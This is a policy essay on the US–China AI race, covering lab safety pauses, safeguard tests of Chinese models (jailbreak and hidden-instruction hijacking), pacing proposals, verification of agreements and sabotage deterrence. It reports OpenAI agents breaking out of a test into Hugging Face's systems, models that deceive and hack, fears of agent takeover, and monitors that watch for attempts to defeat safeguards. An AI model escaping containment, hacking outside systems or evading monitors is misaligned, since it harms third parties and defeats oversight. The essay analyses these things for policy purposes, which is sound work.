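*OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, published by The Decoder, mentions 2025 news reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. Some of the reduction could be harmless, since OpenAI had automated part of its testing. If OpenAI was rushing, competition with China was probably not the main reason, because its closest rivals were American until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Basu, the story broke during OpenAI's annual product launch.

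Companies in the race can still slow down, as OpenAI did after its agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for hacking in its framework. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

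Kimi K3 had come out a month earlier, and newspapers were reporting that America's lead had almost gone. If a close Chinese rival were enough to make American companies cut back on safety, OpenAI should have been doing so that summer. Instead it paused, evidently because the accident mattered more to it than the competition. It might have paused for longer without competitors, but it did not need an agreement with them to pause.

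OpenAI also published one of the few hard numbers on the resources that safety takes. Its new monitoring system watches models as they work and alerts staff to signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. It uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it watches. If a company had no spare compute and monitored everything at that rate, six months of work would take about 7.2 months. The real delay should be shorter, because the monitoring covers only part of the company's work. A two-week pause is about a twelfth of the lag that UK AISI measured in hacking that July. Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a leader several months ahead could accept both delays, but these figures leave out the training run on hold, the security work and the safety research.

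In November Anthropic also slowed down alone, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Nine months earlier it had given up its promise to stop alone. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can keep using a model that it hasn't released. Anthropic's lead over Chinese companies had also grown that autumn, so the pause fits the theory that a longer lead makes caution easier. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the models had become more dangerous.

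### Safeguards on Chinese models

If racing makes followers careless, Chinese models should have weaker safeguards than American ones. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 partly supports this. It tested whether the model would refuse dangerous requests, and whether an outsider could hijack it by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it read.

| Test | How GLM-5.2 did |
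|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even when testers used a public jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals) |
| 10 tasks in building working attacks on software | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than the American models, but fewer than other Chinese models |
| 31 public hijacking attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking attacks developed for each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American closed ones |

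GLM-5.2 could apparently recognise a criminal request when the user stated the purpose, but not when the same work looked like ordinary programming. Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks and break into simulated networks when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to.

CAISI's comparison is harsher on Z.ai than it looks. CAISI tested the American models with the filters their makers add for the public, but it ran GLM-5.2 without such filters, using downloaded weights on its own servers. It warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. For someone worried about terrorists, the unfiltered model is still the right one to test, because anyone can download it. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so CAISI's results show the least help a determined attacker could get.

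Weak safeguards have several possible causes besides haste. A small company such as Z.ai, already short of chips, will struggle to run monitoring that increases its compute use by a fifth. A company that gives its weights away gains less from adding refusals, because users can remove them. If Chinese developers do train on American models' answers, their own models may pick up the skills without the caution.

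GLM-5.2 also did better than the other Chinese models in the comparison on biology questions and resistance to hijacking, even though CAISI's overall estimate of the Chinese lag was falling at the time. If racing simply made models less safe, its results should have been worse. But the models came from different companies, so the improvement may have more to do with Z.ai than with the race.

Since August 2023 the Chinese government has required public chatbots that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment, and Z.ai signed the voluntary safety commitments from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The government's rules focus heavily on political content. Companies that can train a chatbot to avoid forbidden political topics could presumably train it to refuse more questions about dangerous biology, which suggests that priorities matter as well as money. Outside safety grades don't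 divide cleanly by country either. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba safety grades in the D range, and gave the American companies xAI and Meta similar grades.

These results are good evidence that the tested Chinese models have weaker safeguards against some kinds of misuse, but weak evidence that the race with America is the reason.

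### Whether competition pays for safety

Some people think competition makes AI safer, because customers avoid products that fail. "Safety is how trust is earned," Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the signing of the accord. Sam Altman accepted in September that a shift towards safety would have a downside, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

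Some evidence suggests that competition can improve safety. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safety measure that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to adopt, so a good idea at one company can spread to another. Rivalry between states can also raise spending on security. Anthropic plans ambitious research on protecting its systems from "the world's best-resourced attackers", and would have less reason to do so if no foreign government wanted to steal its models.

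The argument that customers will pay for safety is strongest when the customer would suffer the harm. A business will pay for an AI agent that strangers can't hijack, because a hijacked agent would lose the business its data. It has less reason to pay for a model that won't help someone else make a biological weapon. Hugging Face had no part in the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Investors don't seem to insist on much caution either. According to a Reuters report that Basu cites, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

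Governments can also change what the market rewards. An ordinary customer might prefer a supplier that tests for longer, but Hegseth told the Pentagon to favour suppliers that deliver within 30 days. That rule will tend to reward speed among companies competing for Pentagon contracts, so the race between states will also affect competition between companies.

OpenAI's own proposals suggest that its leaders don't expect the market alone to ensure safety. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to "shift incentives" so that safety would keep pace with capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman credited commercial competition with driving progress and giving people choice. They treated competition between countries separately, writing that countries had a growing stake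 in having the most capable systems.

### Telling the two rivalries apart

Facilitators who ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, reported that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. They based these conclusions on what they noticed while running the games. They had no comparison sessions without a foreign rival, so they could not measure how much the rivalry changed players' spending on safety.

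An experiment could test whether the closeness of a foreign rival affects how much teams spend on safety. Researchers would give teams of officials and engineers a fixed budget to divide between capability and safety. They would randomly tell some teams that a foreign rival was two months behind and others that it was twelve months behind. They would need about 63 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. A further group with an equally close domestic rival would show whether it matters that the rival is foreign. Participants would have nothing real at stake, so researchers would still need to check the result against what companies do.

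Companies already have the records needed to check whether commercial rivalry or competition with China is reducing safety work. For each model, they could report how many days of safety testing it had before release and how much compute they used on its safeguards. If testing got shorter after American competitors' launches but not after Chinese ones, commercial rivalry would be the more likely cause. Researchers would need data on many launches, because a single launch can easily coincide with another event, as Kimi K3's did with the Hugging Face break-in.

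Outsiders could test, without anyone's cooperation, whether a shortage of chips explains the weaker safeguards of the Chinese developer Z.ai. The weights of its GLM-5.2 model are public, so CAISI could train a copy to refuse as many dangerous biology questions as American models do, check that it had kept its other abilities, and publish the cost. The shortage would be a poor excuse if the training took a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, but it would explain much more if the training took millions or made the model noticeably worse.

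## What a lead can buy: time for safety work, agreements and threats

A government whose country is six months ahead in AI can use the lead to do safety work, to negotiate agreements, or to back a threat. All three require an estimate of the lead. A wrong estimate does far more damage if the government acts on it by attacking a rival's data centre, which can't be undone, than if it slows down in short steps, because it can measure the lead again after each step.

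### Spending the lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants America to slow down while it is ahead. He gave two reasons in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

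Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these behaviours. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work.

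On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators based inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios column. Amodei still opposes stopping development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

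Suppose America is six months (about 183 days) ahead and China keeps up its present pace. If each wait delays American progress by its full length, America could take three 60-day waits or two 90-day waits before China caught up. It could take fewer if its lead is four months, as UK AISI's hacking tests suggest.

| Lead (months) | Complete 60-day waits | Complete 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
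| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 11 | 5 | 3 |

If the government believed America had a six-month lead and ordered three 60-day waits, but the lead was actually four months, America would end up about two months behind.

The relevant lead is the forward-looking one, the time China will need to reach America's present level. If scaling01's forecast of about eleven months is right, America has time for more delays than the usual backward-looking figures imply.

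The table also overstates how much waiting would delay a company, because the company can continue its research during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI could accelerate its own development. A 60-day wait after every new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. On those figures, a six-month lead would cover the 60-day policy with about eight weeks to spare, while a four-month lead would fall about four days short.

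But 126 days is only about a third of a year, and Amodei hoped for one or two years, which is two to four times as long as a six-month lead. America's lead is therefore long enough for Amodei's waits but not for the delay he thinks would make a large difference. To delay that long safely, America would need China to slow down too, or to fall much further behind.

As a smaller first step, Anthropic won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei said the 14-day period could increase over time, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

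Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Amodei's offer of a 14-day wait per model generation so small that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure. He supposes that Claude will go through six more generations once it begins to improve itself in earnest. The waits would then delay progress by at most 84 days, and only if research stopped completely during each one.

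### David Sacks's objections

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). In September he had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

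He is right that they don't need permission to wait, as Anthropic's 14-day wait shows. But that is between a sixth and a quarter of the time Anthropic wants the law to require. A company that waits much longer on its own risks losing its place to an American competitor, and America's lead over China doesn't reduce that risk. Amodei also writes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. The obstacle is presumably competition law, which generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

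The charge of regulatory capture fits the plan's audits and resident evaluators better than its waiting period. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can absorb the expense of both, which might cripple a small competitor. A waiting period restricts the companies at the frontier most, so it would be a strange rule for them to write in their own interest.

Sacks has also warned that overregulation could make America lose the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer that America has other ways to restrain China and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Sacks's own figures support this. In June he put the lead at six to nine months, which is 57 to 148 days longer than the delay that Gould and Bostock calculated. He would have a stronger case if the lead were four months, or if that delay came on top of long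 waits for audits and government approval.

A regulator could try this without an exact estimate of the lag. Testers examine new Chinese models every few months, so the regulator could check their results after each wait and shorten or cancel the next one. But public tests would miss a strong Chinese model that had not been released. And if an American company sold its new model during the wait, a Chinese company could use it for AI research while the American company was not allowed to.

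### The Washington agreement and the November deadline

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised one "in November 2026". The White House had announced that both sides would use Trump's new term, but China's English text did not.

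According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the channel grew out of an American proposal for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for an alert or what each side would have to tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

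The White House set limits on the talks from the start. Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Within a week of the summit, he rejected calls for joint safety work with China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more encouraging on 10 November. He said Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

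The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but it mentions no session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement that Xinhua's account doesn't include. Trump spoke against global AI rules the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents discussed AI before the end of November, so either government could count the promise as kept, but their conversation is a poor substitute for a meeting where specialists compare their tests.

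An incident channel is useful however large the lag is. If a group of AI agents escapes from an American company and starts attacking Chinese networks, a quick warning would help whether China is two months behind or twelve. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

### What each side would need to verify

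An agreement to limit AI development would be much harder, because each side would want proof that the other was keeping to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, that the chips have many ordinary uses, and that a country that secretly carries on could take the lead. Older arms treaties also relied on inspection systems and trust that took decades to build.

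| What to verify | What inspectors could do | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them in declared data centres and compare the total with factory and sales records | Hide smuggled chips, or rent chips abroad |
| Large training runs | Check electricity and network records, and repeat part of the training | Pass the run off as ordinary customer use, or split it between sites |
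| Unreleased models | Work inside the companies and test new models | Keep the best model somewhere undeclared |

The researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, which would make it easier to repeat part of the training run. An inspector could rerun the steps between two snapshots and check that the result matched the second one.

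Small training runs would be almost impossible to police. Moonshot has published enough about Kimi K2, the basis for its Kimi K2 Thinking model, for outsiders to estimate how much computation its pre-training took. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb this required

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations.

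An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them could finish the job in about nine days. Those 10,000 chips are less than 0.4 per cent of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that Zakaria thinks Chinese developers can use. The low and high estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million.

A limit on very large runs would be easier to enforce. The same 10,000 hidden chips would need more than two years to complete a run a hundred times larger, about the size Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. But Kimi K2 Thinking roughly matched Grok 4 without a run of that size, so negotiators would have to lower the limit as training methods improved.

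Unreleased models are hard for a rival state to check. Amodei wants evaluators from independent groups such as METR, which tests AI models, to have the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. These evaluators could tell Washington whether Anthropic was keeping its promises. But Beijing would have little reason to believe an American evaluator, and Washington would not want a Chinese one working inside Anthropic. The two sides could instead agree on a test, run it on a sealed computer and share only the score, but they would still need to know that the company had handed over its best model.

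### Why leaders and followers want different terms

Suppose Northland is six months ahead of Southland and both are worried enough about AI to negotiate. They could still disagree about almost every term of an agreement.

| Proposed term | What happens to Northland's lead | Who likes it more |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop training now | It becomes permanent | Northland |
| Both wait 60 days after each new model | It stays at about six months | Northland |
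| Neither may pass an agreed level of capability | It disappears about six months after Northland reaches that level | Southland |
| Both may use the same amount of compute | It probably shrinks | Southland |

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed something close to the agreed level of capability. According to Ya Libnan, they want shared limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and they want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. If China joined such a scheme, it could catch up whenever American companies stopped at a threshold.

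Amodei's terms are better for America. He wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would have to accept both a slower pace and a continuing shortage of chips, which would appeal to its leaders only if they feared AI itself. In November the United States was tightening its controls with new restrictions on AI chips, which *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) describes as a test of the two countries' improved relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the summit left unresolved. Washington could offer chips in return for inspections, but they would help China reduce the lead that gave Washington its bargaining power.

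Overconfidence harms these negotiations more than pessimism does. If Northland thinks it is a year ahead when it is only four months ahead, it may hold out for terms that Southland has no reason to accept. Pessimism can help, because two governments that each expect to fall behind would both gain from a freeze. Each would also be more afraid of the other cheating, so the freeze would need good inspections.

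### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that if one state came close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. A state that expected this would have less reason to pursue such an AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

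The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival could first spy on the project, then have a hacker or an insider secretly damage a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors think both superpowers can already do much of this. To make the arrangement more stable, they suggest that governments make the steps clear to each other and build large data centres away from cities.

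The leader is likely to come close to dominance first, so this threat falls mainly on the leader. Evidence from 2026 suggests that is America, so China would be threatening American data centres. America's lead in hacking would help it defend its networks and attack Chinese ones, but wouldn't stop a missile. If MAIM works, a lead is worth less, because the leader can't safely use it to dominate anyone.

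The threat depends on the rival having good warning. In Gan's model, the race between three labs lasts only 18 months, so a rival would have to notice, decide and act within that time. By comparison, American intelligence took 45 months to correct its estimate of the missile gap.

False alarms are just as serious. Suppose Northland's agencies face 1,000 situations in which Southland might be attempting to dominate, and it is doing so in 50 of them. The agencies recognise 80 per cent of the real attempts and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other cases. They will then give 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, and miss ten real attempts. If Northland attacked after every warning, about 70 per cent of its attacks would be mistakes. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 19 per cent of its attacks on Southland, a nuclear power, would still be mistakes.

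*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that states may get too little warning of a rival's progress. Large data centres are visible, but Washington was surprised by DeepSeek even though it knew about China's computing industry. Defenders of MAIM can answer that AI companies have thousands of employees and imperfect security, so spies should be able to learn what satellites can't show. That may be true of a company like Anthropic, but it would be less true of a secret government project, the kind a rival would most want to find.

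Other critics doubt that the threat is believable. In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a government would have to attack first, over research that might become dangerous. AI also improves gradually, so there is no obvious event, like a missile launch, that both sides would recognise as crossing the limit. A president might reasonably choose to wait another month rather than start a war.

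Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI company can keep copies of its model in several places, and bombing one data centre doesn't remove what its researchers know. The threat of sabotage could also give both countries a reason to move their most advanced work underground, leaving each with less warning of the other's progress.

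Deterrence by sabotage looks the least realistic of the three uses, because it requires the best intelligence and leaves the least room to correct a mistake.

### Evidence that would change the picture

Anthropic could show whether waiting is worthwhile by publishing what its staff found during each 14-day wait and whether they changed the model as a result. If they regularly found serious faults near the end of the 14 days, that would be a good argument for a longer wait. If they found nothing, the company would need a better plan for using the time before asking Congress for a 60-day wait. Anthropic's six-week training delay is longer than the sampling error in CAISI's estimates, so testers might be able to detect a loss of that size during 2027, although other companies' releases could hide it.

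For an agreement, a trial inspection would provide the most useful evidence. Each country would name one large data centre and let the other estimate its chips from satellite pictures and electricity use. Inspectors would then go in and count the chips. China could start with Huawei's site at Horinger, which Epoch AI estimates has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. If outside estimates were usually within 10 per cent, negotiators could rely on fewer visits. A dated record of a session of the dialogue, with a written definition of an incident, would be a smaller sign of progress.

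US intelligence agencies could use their own records to test whether they would detect a rival's model early enough to sabotage it. For every leading Chinese model since DeepSeek's R1, they could compare the date they first knew about it with its release date. They could also count the reports of powerful models that turned out not to exist. The results would have to stay secret, but the congressional intelligence committees could see them. If the agencies usually learned about a model only when it was released, they could not give a president the warning that MAIM requires.
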